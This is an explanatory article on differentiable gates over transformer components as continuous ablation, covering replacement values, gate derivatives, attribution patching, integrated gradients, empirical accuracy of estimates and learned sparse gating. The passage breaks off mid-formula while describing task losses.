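# Differentiable gates on transformer components as continuous ablation

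## What is a gate, and how does it make ablation continuous?

Ablation tests what a part of a neural network does by disabling it, running the network again and comparing the two outputs. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, the part can be a whole block of computation, a single neuron or a single connection. Ablation usually leaves the part either fully on or fully off. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the part's output, which makes ablation continuous. The part works normally at 1, contributes nothing at 0, and is scaled down at values in between. The model's trained weights stay frozen. A component is any part that can have a gate.

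Continuous gates are useful because there are far too many possible ablations to test each one. A model with $n$ components has $2^n$ different sets of components that could be removed, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$ for 96 components, and the effect of removing a set is often not the sum of the effects of removing its members one at a time. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting numbers in the direction that lowers an error, can adjust all the gates in the same step. It can't do this with on/off switches because they have no slope.

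### The parts of a decoder-only transformer

A decoder-only transformer, the design of the GPT and Llama models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts out, at every position, a probability for each token that might come next. The name sets it apart from older translation models, which had a separate encoder for the source sentence. The first step turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in a large model. From then on the model keeps one running vector per token position, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer contains two sublayers, an attention block and an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, which is a small neural network of the older, plainer kind). A sublayer takes the residual stream $h$ as its input, computes an output vector $f(h)$ of the same length, and adds that vector to the stream:

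$$h_{\text{new}} = h + f(h)$$

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which determine the probabilities. Each sublayer adds its output to the stream, so the stream's final value is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the sublayers. This makes a transformer easy to gate, because scaling one term of the sum doesn't change the vector's shape, so the rest of the model can still process it.

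Information passes between token positions only in the attention block. Each block has several parallel heads, 32 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B. At each position, a head assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, using the softmax function to make the weights positive and sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the vectors, called values, that it has computed at those positions. The block then concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by one matrix, the output projection, to get the vector that is added to the residual stream.

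The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (the activation function) to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each output of the activation function is the activation of one neuron. The second matrix holds one vector per neuron, and each neuron adds its vector, scaled by its activation, to the block's output.

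Each sublayer normalises the stream before working on it, rescaling it to a standard size. Most current models do this by dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Normalisation matters for gates because it makes the size of each component's contribution depend on the size of all the others.

Because the stream is a sum, the input of any component contains a separate term for each earlier component. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) treat each term as an edge, meaning a connection from the earlier component's output to the later one's input. Edges connect distant layers as well as neighbouring ones, so their number grows with the square of the number of components. The graph of GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, has about 32,000 edges in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*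 (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), while Bhaskar and colleagues report 3.88 million for CodeLlama-13B. A circuit is a subset of the components or edges that is enough to reproduce a behaviour when the researcher ablates everything else.

### What stands in for an ablated component

Downstream components still receive a value from the ablated one, so the experimenter has to choose that value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives exact definitions of the usual choices. Here $a(x)$ denotes the component's output on input $x$.

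- Zero ablation replaces $a(x)$ with a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the average of the component's output over a dataset.
- Resample ablation replaces it with $a(x')$, the output on another input $x'$ drawn at random from the same dataset.

Suppose the prompt is "Mary and John went to the shop, and Mary handed something to", and one attention head carries the information that the answer is John. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the same average output on every prompt. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output from another prompt, which might carry the information that the answer is Alice.

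Counterfactual ablation is similar to resampling, but the experimenter chooses the other input deliberately. They write a corrupted version of each prompt, changing only the names, and take the replacement value from there. Li and Janson class this as only partial ablation, because the corrupted prompt depends on the original and the replacement value can still carry information about it. They propose using a constant instead, selected by gradient descent to change the model's original predictions as little as possible.

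Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that switching between zero, mean and resample ablation may change the circuit that a search recovers for the same model and task. Zero ablation has the worst reputation of the three because it can push the model far from anything it computes in practice, but it is sometimes the right choice. Conmy and colleagues tested their search algorithm on two tiny transformers compiled from programs, so the true circuits were known. The algorithm did poorly with values from corrupted inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

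These differences reflect a distinction Li and Janson draw between two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the component would have contributed on this input, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing is damage from the replacement value itself. That value may carry false information (that the answer is Alice), or it may clash with what the remaining components supply, so that later activations take values that never arose in training.

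### The gated equation

The simplest gate sits on a sublayer and scales its output before the addition:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + g \cdot f(h), \qquad 0 \le g \le 1$$

With $g = 1$ this is the ordinary update. With $g = 0$ the sublayer drops out and the stream passes through unchanged, which is zero ablation. To reach the other kinds of ablation, let $a$ be the component's actual output and $b$ the replacement value, and put a mixture of the two in place of the output:

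$$g \cdot a + (1 - g) \cdot b$$

At $g = 1$ the second term vanishes and the component is intact. At $g = 0$ only $b$ is left, which is mean ablation if $b$ is the mean and resample ablation if $b$ comes from another input. Setting $b = 0$ gives back the first formula. Rearranged as $b + g(a - b)$, the expression describes a straight line from $b$ to $a$, with $g$ as the fraction of the distance covered. Gating therefore always compares the component's output with a particular replacement value, and different values of $b$ give different lines.

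De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, used this form early on for gates on input tokens and hidden states, with a learned vector as $b$. They included $b$ because multiplying by zero alone assumes that the zero vector carries no information, and nothing in a model's training guarantees that.

At $g = 0.5$, every later component computes on the altered stream, so the final prediction is one the altered model actually makes, not an average of the intact and ablated models' predictions. In that sense, a half-open gate is as real an intervention as a closed one. But it can create a state that does not occur in normal use. If a head adds one vector when it finds a repeated name and another when it does not, the point halfway between them corresponds to neither case, and training never fitted the later layers to it. Li and Janson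 make their point about unfamiliar activations for complete replacement, but it also applies to mixtures. The harm varies by component, and one whose output naturally ranges from small to large may look ordinary at half strength.

Normalisation also distorts the gate's effect. For example, if the stream is $(4, 0)$ and a component adds $(0, 4)$, the sum with the gate open is $(4, 4)$, and the next sublayer receives $(1, 1)$ after division by the root mean square. With the gate at 0.5, the sum is $(4, 2)$ and the sublayer receives about $(1.26, 0.63)$. With the gate closed, it receives about $(1.41, 0)$. Halving the component's output therefore leaves 63 per cent of its contribution and makes everything else in the stream 26 per cent larger.

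A gate of 0.5, or even 0.1, can still let through all of a component's information, because shrinking a vector doesn't change its direction and a later layer with large enough weights can undo the scaling. De Cao and colleagues therefore count any gate above zero as a leak. Strictly, only a fully closed gate ablates a component, so Bhaskar and colleagues round their gates to 0 or 1 after the search and evaluate the resulting circuit.

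### Where the multiplication goes

A gate's granularity is the size of the component it controls, and it determines where the gate goes in the computation. A sublayer's gate multiplies the sublayer's output just before it is added to the residual stream, as in the formula above. Some models normalise the sublayer's output a second time before adding it, and in those models the gate must come after this second normalisation. Otherwise the division by the root mean square would cancel the gate, because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change the normalised result. The gate would then have no effect at any value above zero and would remove the sublayer abruptly at zero.

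For an attention head the standard place is between the weighted average and the output projection. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, use this position on Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their gated head output is

$$Z = g \cdot (A V)$$

where $A$ holds the attention weights and $V$ the values. After the projection the heads' contributions are mixed together in one vector, and a single number can no longer pick one out. Placed here, the gate leaves the attention weights alone. The head still selects the same positions to copy from and only the strength of the copy changes. A gate on the values would have the same effect in a model where each head has its own, but many recent models let several heads share one set. In a layer with 32 heads and 4 sets of values, a gate on one set would scale eight heads at once.

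A gate on a neuron multiplies the neuron's activation after the activation function, which scales the vector that the neuron adds to the block's output. If the gate came before the activation function, halving the input would usually not halve the output, because most activation functions are curved. As the gate moved from 1 to 0, the neuron's contribution would then change along a different curve for every neuron and token.

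Edges need more work. When a researcher closes the edge from component $j$ to component $i$, only $i$ should stop receiving $j$'s output, while all other components go on receiving it as before. The gate therefore belongs at the input of $i$. If $y_j$ is the output of $j$, $\tilde{y}_j$ its output on the corrupted prompt and $h_i$ the normal input of $i$, the gated input is

$$h_i - (1 - g)(y_j - \tilde{y}_j)$$

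A single running sum is no longer enough, because each component now has its own input. Bhaskar and colleagues rebuild the forward pass to keep a list of all earlier outputs and compute a separate gated sum for every component, which uses considerably more memory. Gating a whole component is equivalent to giving all its outgoing edges the same gate value. Their method uses both kinds of gate. It multiplies each edge's gate by a gate on the component where the edge starts, because with edge gates alone the search had trouble closing enough of them.

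### Similar mechanisms that are not ablation

The word "gate" has other uses in this literature, and some have formulas that look nearly identical. Each gate described so far is a number that is the same for all inputs and token positions, and a researcher adds it to an already trained model.

Gated attention builds gates into the architecture to improve the model. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues multiply each head's output by $\sigma(XW)$, where $X$ is the normalised stream, $W$ is a trained matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This position worked best of those they compared, and it is also where Nam and colleagues put their gates. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of gate in the same position. With one gate per head, Qiu and colleagues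 lowered the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of a 15-billion-parameter model from 6.026 to 5.792. The gate takes a new value at every token, and the rest of the network is trained with it in place, so a low value is part of the intact model's normal operation, not an ablation. Ablating a head in such a model requires multiplying its output by a further, fixed gate.

De Cao and colleagues take an intermediate approach: they keep the analysed model frozen but use a small additional network to compute new gates for each input.

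Llama and many other current models replace the plain MLP with a gated MLP, which computes two projections of the input, applies an activation function to one, and multiplies the two together neuron by neuron. Engineers call the projection that goes through the activation function the gate projection. It is not a gate in the sense used here, because its values after activation depend on the input and, with the usual activation function, can be far larger than 1 or slightly negative. A researcher's gate on a neuron in such a block multiplies the product of the two projections.

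Multipliers for steering a model's behaviour may go above 1. In the expression $b + g(a - b)$, setting $g$ to 2 overshoots the component's actual output, $a$, which amplifies the component and cannot be interpreted as partial removal. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) does something similar with learned weights on attention heads and MLP blocks in a frozen model. The weights start at 1, and the formula does not confine them to the range from 0 to 1. Keng and Sun split the logits into a sum of direct contributions from each component and reweight the terms of that sum, so turning a component down does not alter what later components receive from it. A gate inside the forward pass changes both the component's direct contribution and what later components receive.

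### Origins

Gates on transformer components were first used to study and shrink translation models. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each attention head's output by a mask variable of 0 or 1. They removed the 96 encoder self-attention heads of a translation model one at a time. Only 8 of the removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and half of those improved it. They never set the mask between 0 and 1, but they quickly estimated each head's importance by differentiating the loss with respect to the mask.

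In the same year, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) multiplied each head's output by a learned scalar gate before the output projection. Unlike the usual gates in neural networks, these gates did not depend on the input. During training, their values were sampled from a distribution that can produce exact zeros and ones, and a penalty on the number of open gates pushed them towards closing. On English to Russian translation, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered BLEU, the standard score of translation quality, by 0.15 points. However, the encoder's weights were trained along with the gates. The result therefore shows that an encoder can be trained to work with ten heads, which is a weaker claim than that the original encoder relied on only ten.

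*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) tested whether BERT, a 2018 language model, already contains the means to do tasks such as tagging parts of speech. It kept the pre-trained weights fixed and searched for a subset that does the task when all the others are zero. The masks multiplied the weights themselves, individually or in groups as large as a neuron or an entire matrix. A small classifier on top still had to learn the task from examples. The masked network tagged 93.4 per cent of words correctly, compared with 90.3 per cent for a conventional probe, a small network trained on BERT's outputs. Both did much worse on a fully randomised BERT, so most of the ability came from the pre-trained model.

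Two years later Conmy and colleagues adapted this method to the search for circuits. They dropped the classifier and trained the mask to make the masked model's predictions match the full model's. They also moved the mask from the weights to the activations, where it interpolates between the output on the real prompt and the output on a corrupted one. This version had all the elements of the general formula, applied to a frozen language model. Edge gates followed in 2024, and head gates from Nam and colleagues, who use the term "soft ablation", in 2025. Both continuous and binary gates are in current use. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) fits head gates anywhere between 0 and 1, while *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses only 0 or 1 in the forward pass and the gradient of a smooth gate in the backward pass, so the model never computes with a partially ablated head.

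## What does the derivative with respect to a gate measure?

The derivative of the loss with respect to a gate is the rate at which the loss changes as the gate begins to move. Measuring the effect of ablating each component takes one run of the model per component, but a researcher can compute the derivative for every gate at once and use it to estimate those effects. The derivative describes only a very small movement of the gate, though, while ablation moves the gate all the way from 1 to 0.

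### The derivative for one gate

Let $z = b + g(a - b)$ be the vector that later components receive, where $a$ is the component's actual output and $b$ the replacement value. Moving $g$ moves $z$ along the direction $a - b$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = \nabla_z L \cdot (a - b)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and each entry of the gradient $\nabla_z L$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the corresponding entry of $z$. The dot denotes the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. At $g = 1$ the vector $z$ equals $a$, so the gradient is computed on the intact model. If one gate acts at several token positions, the derivative is the sum of the inner products over those positions.

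The derivative therefore depends on how far the component's output is from the replacement value $b$ and on how strongly the loss responds to movement in that direction. A component with a large output can have a derivative of zero. Changing $b$ from zeros to a mean also changes the derivative.

Suppose $a - b = (2, 1)$ and the gradient is $(-0.3, 0.1)$. The derivative is $-0.6 + 0.1 = -0.5$, so opening the gate lowers the loss and the component is helping. If the loss kept changing at this rate all the way to $g = 0$, ablation would raise it by 0.5. In general,

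$$L(0) - L(1) \approx -\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial g}\right|_{g=1}$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to a gate $g$ gives a first-order estimate of the effect of ablating the component. The estimate is exact if the loss is linear in $g$. Otherwise, its error depends on how the loss curves as $g$ changes.

The estimate takes little compute because one backward pass, the procedure that supplies gradients for training, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every intermediate vector in the network. Each gate then requires only one inner product.

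### Head importance scores and attribution patching

The head importance score of Michel and colleagues is this derivative with $b = 0$. They take its absolute value on each example and then average over the data:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| a_h(x) \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_h(x)} \right|$$

They found the absolute value crucial, because large positive and negative contributions from different examples otherwise cancel. This cancellation is expected in a trained model. Turning down a head's gate with $b = 0$ has the same effect as shrinking the head's part of the output projection, and training adjusts those weights until small changes no longer lower the average loss. By the end, the signed derivative averaged over the training data should be close to zero for every head, including the important ones. The absolute value avoids the cancellation but doesn't show whether the head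 helps or harms.

Attribution patching is the same calculation with a replacement value from a corrupted prompt. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, proposed it as a fast approximation to activation patching, which is the usual name for ablation with values from another run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. They score each edge by

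$$(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the edge's values on the original and the corrupted prompt. This is the gate derivative with its sign reversed. The whole procedure takes a forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass. *AtP* (2024) gives the same count for scoring all the nodes of a model, of which there may be billions.

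*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives each component a patching strength $t_i$, which equals $1 - g_i$, and writes the model's score as a function $F(t)$ of all the strengths. The attribution score is the derivative of $F$ with respect to $t_i$ at zero, and the exact effect is the change in $F$ when $t_i$ goes from 0 to 1.

Some losses make the derivative useless. Conmy and colleagues recommended the KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the intact model's. It reaches its minimum, zero, in the intact model, where all gates are open, so every gate's derivative is zero there. Syed and colleagues instead used task scores such as the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. A search that learns gate values can still use the KL divergence, because it also evaluates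 the model with gates partly closed.

### Integrating the derivative

Adding up the derivative over the whole path of the gate removes the approximation:

$$L(1) - L(0) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial g}\, dg$$

The exact effect of an ablation is the average of the derivative between $g = 0$ and $g = 1$. In practice, one approximates this by averaging the derivative at a few values of $g$. For a single component, this is not a useful shortcut, since one forward pass with $g = 0$ gives the exact answer with less computation.

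Integration becomes more useful when all the gates move together. Set every gate to the same value $t$, raise $t$ from 0 to 1, and record each gate's derivative along the way:

$$S_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial g_i}(t, \ldots, t)\, dt, \qquad \sum_i S_i = L(1, \ldots, 1) - L(0, \ldots, 0)$$

The scores $S_i$ are integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. Each backward pass computes the derivatives for all the gates, so ten values of $t$ require ten passes however many gates there are. The scores add up exactly to the effect of removing all the components. However, a single $S_i$ is a share of that joint effect and can differ greatly from the effect of removing component $i$ alone.

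Circuit researchers use several versions of this method. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested two of them in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. One interpolates the token embeddings between two prompts, and the other interpolates activations inside the model, which takes more passes the more layers the model has. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) describes a third version that interpolates the edge masks. These masks are the gates, so the sum rule above applies directly. Interpolating the embeddings takes the model's internal states along a different path, so the edge scores need not have the same sum.

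### Two gates that depend on each other

The difference between these quantities is easiest to see with two components and a score $m$ that is 1 when both are intact and 0 when both are removed. If the components are redundant, so that either one is enough, $m = g_1 + g_2 - g_1 g_2$. If both are required, $m = g_1 g_2$. If they contribute independently, $m = (g_1 + g_2)/2$.

| | Redundant | Independent | Need each other |
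|---|---|---|---|
| Change in $m$ when one gate closes | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Change in $m$ when both close | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Derivative for each gate at (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Derivative for each gate at (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated score for each gate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixed second derivative | −1 | 0 | +1 |

For redundant components, the derivative with respect to $g_1$ is $1 - g_2$, which is zero in the intact model. This matches the single ablation, since closing one gate changes nothing, but it makes both components look irrelevant even though removing them together destroys the behaviour. When the behaviour requires both components, the derivative is $g_2$, which is 1 in the intact model. This also matches the single ablation, but the two derivatives add up to twice the effect of removing both.

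Integrated scores add up to the right total in each case. With both gates at $t$, the derivative is $1 - t$ for redundant components and $t$ for components that only work together. Both integrate to 0.5 from 0 to 1. Two scores of 0.5 therefore show a researcher that both components matter, but not whether one would be enough.

The mixed second derivative, $\partial^2 m / \partial g_1 \partial g_2$, fills this gap. It measures how the effect of one gate changes as the other moves. A negative value means that each component matters less when the other is present, and a positive value means that it matters more. Tan and colleagues derive the exact relation for two edges that feed the same component. In terms of gates, it reads

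$$L(0,0) - L(0,1) - L(1,0) + L(1,1) = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial g_1\, \partial g_2}\, dg_1\, dg_2$$

The left side is the effect of closing both gates minus the sum of the effects of closing each one alone. In the table's examples the mixed derivative is constant, so one evaluation gives the whole interaction. In a real model it varies with the gate values, so its value at the intact model is only a local estimate. Tan and colleagues show that for small changes $d_1$ and $d_2$ in the two edges' messages, the interaction is approximately $d_1^\top Q\, d_2$, where $Q$ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the score with respect to the shared input. The derivation requires a smooth function, so it fails at the kinks of some activation functions, though the left side of the equation is still defined there.

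First-order scores omit the interaction between two gates. Integrated gradients include it but divide it between the gates, so a product term of $+1$ or $-1$ can't be identified from the two equal scores that result. A related method, Integrated Hessians, computes an interaction for each pair of gates, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of gates.

The derivative also depends on where it is taken, as the rows for (1, 1) and (0, 0) show. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion for edges in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They describe redundant edges as an OR relation and edges that need each other as an AND relation. By their analysis, first-order scores from the intact run find the AND edges and miss the OR edges entirely, while scores from the corrupted run find the OR edges and miss the AND edges. They checked this on a small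 one-layer transformer built to contain these relations. They propose searching from both runs and comparing the results. Edges found only from the intact run are AND edges, edges found only from the corrupted run are OR edges, and edges found from both contribute additively.

Methods that close gates one after another do somewhat better on redundant components. Once $g_1$ is at 0, the derivative with respect to $g_2$ rises from 0 to 1, so the search keeps the second component, but it still reports only one of the two. Makou and colleagues cite this kind of rerouting as one reason many edges in language models are individually dispensable.

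### Why the response to a single gate can be flat

In the two-gate examples, $m$ is linear in each gate separately, so the derivative exactly predicts the effect of ablating either component alone. In real networks, the response to a single gate is also nonlinear, partly because of normalisation.

Suppose the rest of the residual stream is $(1, 0)$ and the gated component adds $(0, 10)$. After normalisation, only the direction of the sum reaches the next sublayer. Take as the score the second entry's share of the vector's length:

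$$s(g) = \frac{10g}{\sqrt{1 + 100g^2}}$$

The value of $s$ is 0.995 with the gate open ($g = 1$), 0.981 at $g = 0.5$ and 0.707 at $g = 0.1$, so nearly all of the change happens as the gate approaches 0. The derivative at $g = 1$ is just under 0.01, so the first-order estimate of the effect of closing the gate is about 1 per cent of the true effect.

The size of this error depends on how large the component's output is relative to the rest of the stream. If the two are perpendicular and the output is $c$ times as long, the derivative at $g = 1$ is a fraction $1/(1 + c^2)$ of the full effect on $s$. This fraction is 99 per cent for $c = 0.1$, half for $c = 1$ and 1 per cent for $c = 10$. By this calculation, normalisation should cause little error for a single neuron and much more for a whole sublayer with a large output.

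Integrating along the path recovers the effect only if some of the points lie in the steep part near zero. In this example, averaging the derivatives at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gives 0.79 instead of 0.995, and almost all of it comes from the point at 0.1. The same can happen when all the gates move together, because the original token vector stays in the stream at full strength and dominates only when the gates are nearly closed.

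Attention has a similar flat region. When the softmax gives one position a weight close to 1, small changes in the scores behind it have almost no effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that at the other extreme, a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.001 that is about 7, and a derivative in the intact model does not show what would happen after such a change.

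Taking the derivative at the midpoint, $g = 0.5$, is a simple improvement because the leading error from constant curvature cancels there. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that midpoint gradients come close to the exact patching effect. On mirrored sets of prompts, the usual estimate's error is about twice the midpoint error and has the opposite sign. In the extreme example above, though, the derivative at 0.5 is 0.075, still less than a tenth of the true effect.

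### How well the estimates match real ablations

In an early test, Syed and colleagues compared first-order scores with exact patching for the edges of a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the fitted line suggested that the scores overstated the effects by about a factor of two. They then gradually moved the edge with the most extreme score from its clean to its corrupted value. The logit difference rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope predicted too large a change. In the normalisation example, by contrast, the initial slope predicts too small a change, because the score falls slowly at first and steeply at the end as the gate closes.

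The broadest recent test is by Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They covered models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters and measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tried to correct the estimate with the second derivative. In gate terms, the second-order estimate is

$$L(0) \approx L(1) - L'(1) + \tfrac{1}{2} L''(1)$$

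One more backward pass per component gives $L''$. When the path is too curved for one such step, they divide it into several. The table gives some of their results for attention heads and other components. "Names" is the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name, and "facts" is factual completion.

| Model and task | First-order | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated over ten points |
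|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

For names in GPT-2 and Llama, the correction removes more than four fifths of the first-order estimate's error, so curvature along the gate's path explains most of it. In Pythia-410M, a single second-order step increases the error because the change in activation is too large for a local expansion. The results on facts are harder to explain, because an error of about 40 per cent remains even though the integral for a single gate is exact in the limit and two numerical methods agree on Gemma to within 0.1 points. Either the effect is concentrated in a short stretch of the path that both methods miss, or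 the error has a source other than curvature.

Zhang and Wang trace the curvature to the part of the network after the patched component. The second derivative through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the local function was therefore worse than none. They suggest using the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate as a warning sign. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. Checking a flagged component by ordinary ablation takes one forward pass, which is less compute than the forward pass and two backward passes needed for the second-order correction.

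Poor estimates can still produce a usable ranking. On the names task in GPT-2, first-order scores recovered 19 of the 20 heads that exact patching ranked highest. The errors matter most for individual heads. One head that detects repeated names ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by first-order score, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

In a GPT-2 example, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error, and that on a single prompt many components' errors had the same sign. They therefore measured a small sample of components exactly and shifted all the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with spending the same computing time on exact checks of the largest estimates. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the reduction was 14 to 18 per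 cent.

The same experiments suggest that first-order scores can be very accurate for neurons, though the accuracy depends heavily on the task. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, 32 exact checks were enough to reduce the total error to 1 per cent of the total effect on a subject-verb agreement task. Reaching the same accuracy took 2,416 checks on the names task and 5,664 on factual completion.

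Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove the errors, because a component's estimate tends to be wrong in the same direction each time. Zhang and colleagues used corrections learned from a separate set of prompts to cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual completion in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The same procedure raised the error by 52 per cent on the names task in one of the models.

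The first-order estimate can fail outside ordinary language models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared first-order and exact effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions, and found no significant correlation between them ($r = 0.089$). For one type of instruction change, involving directions, the first-order method predicted its largest positive effect, but the exact effect was negative.

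Accurate single-ablation effects don't guarantee a good circuit either. Mueller and colleagues built circuits of many sizes from each method's edge scores and measured how far the circuits' behaviour was from the full model's. A score of 0 is best, and random circuits typically score about 0.7. On the names task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the result was 0.15 for first-order scores, 0.01 to 0.02 for integrated scores, and 0.49 for exact patching of each edge. Exact patching used fewer examples because it is slow, which may account for part of the gap. But it also scores each edge with all the others intact, while a circuit removes many edges at once. On GPT-2, exact patching did slightly better than the other methods, with 0.02 against 0.03.

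Integration does not always improve the circuit. On Llama-3.1 8B, Mueller and colleagues measured 0.01 on the names task with both first-order and integrated scores. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, first-order scores did best at 0.18, compared with 0.22 and 0.37 for the two integrated versions.

Michel and colleagues found a similar result for whole heads in 2019. Removing heads in order of their gate derivatives preserved more of the model's performance than removing them in order of the effect measured by ablating each head alone. They could remove about 20 per cent of the heads from a translation model and 40 per cent from BERT in the derivative order before performance noticeably fell.

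## How are gate values learned?

Learning gate values is ordinary neural-network training in which only the gates change. It takes five steps:

1. Freeze the model's weights and put a gate on every component of the chosen granularity.
2. Start the gates at or near 1, so that the search begins from the intact model.
3. Run batches of text through the gated model and use gradient descent to lower the sum of a task loss and a sparsity penalty. The task loss measures how badly the gated model does the job in question, and the penalty grows with the number or size of the open gates.
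4. Round each gate to 0 or 1.
5. Test the rounded model on new text, and compare it with the full model and with models that have lost the same number of components at random.

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* applies this procedure to the 1,200 attention heads of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each head has a learned number $\theta_i$, and its gate is 1 if $\sigma(\theta_i) > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise. Every $\theta_i$ starts at 5.0, where the sigmoid is 0.993. Training then minimises

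$$\max(0,\; L_{\text{gated}} - L_{\text{full}} - \log r) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\theta_i)$$

$L_{\text{gated}}$ and $L_{\text{full}}$ are the gated and full models' next-token prediction losses, and $r$ is the allowed ratio of their perplexities. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a ratio of $r$ means the loss rises by $\log r$. With $r = 1$, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and 1,000 training steps on Wikipedia text, the search kept 471 heads. Perplexity on a separate part of the same dataset fell from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing the same number of heads at random raised it to 146.82 on average, so the result depends on which heads the search removed.

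### Three kinds of task loss

The pruned GPT-2 XL predicts its test text better than the original does. This is useful if the aim is a good model, but a circuit is supposed to reproduce the original model's behaviour. The task loss largely determines whether a search finds a better predictor or a circuit that matches the original.

One option is to maximise the likelihood of the target by minimising $-\log p_g(y \mid x)$, where $p_g$ is the gated model's probability for the right answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. This loss identifies components that help to produce $y$. It does not compare the gated model with the full model, so closing a head that raises the probability of a wrong answer lowers the loss. The first term in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* does not reward beating the original model. However, the paper reports the gates with the lowest ratio of gated to original loss on any batch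 during training, and this selection rule does reward improvement.

The logit difference can produce a much larger effect because it has no upper limit. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained edge gates to maximise it on the names task in GPT-2. On a scale where the full model scores 1, their circuits scored 10.59 on average across many circuit sizes. The circuits favour the right name about ten times as strongly as the full model does, so they poorly describe how confident that model is.

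The second kind of loss is the KL divergence from the full model's output distribution to the gated model's. It is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities, so the gated model has to reproduce the full model's mistakes and doubts as well as its correct answers. The question here is which components are enough for what the model actually does. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, add a term for the right answer:

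$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_g) + \max\big(0,\; m - (\text{logit}_{\text{right}} - \text{logit}_{\text{wrong}})\big)$$

The second term is zero once the right answer leads by a margin $m$, so there is no benefit to widening the lead further. But the two terms conflict on prompts that the full model gets wrong.

A third loss contrasts two sets of text, and it answers the question of which few components one can remove to stop one behaviour without disturbing another. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, used it to suppress false claims that a model makes with confidence. They first shortlisted MLP neurons by the size of activation times gradient, which is the absolute gate derivative for zero ablation. They then learned gates on the shortlist only. Their gates count 1 as closed. With 1 as open, the objective is

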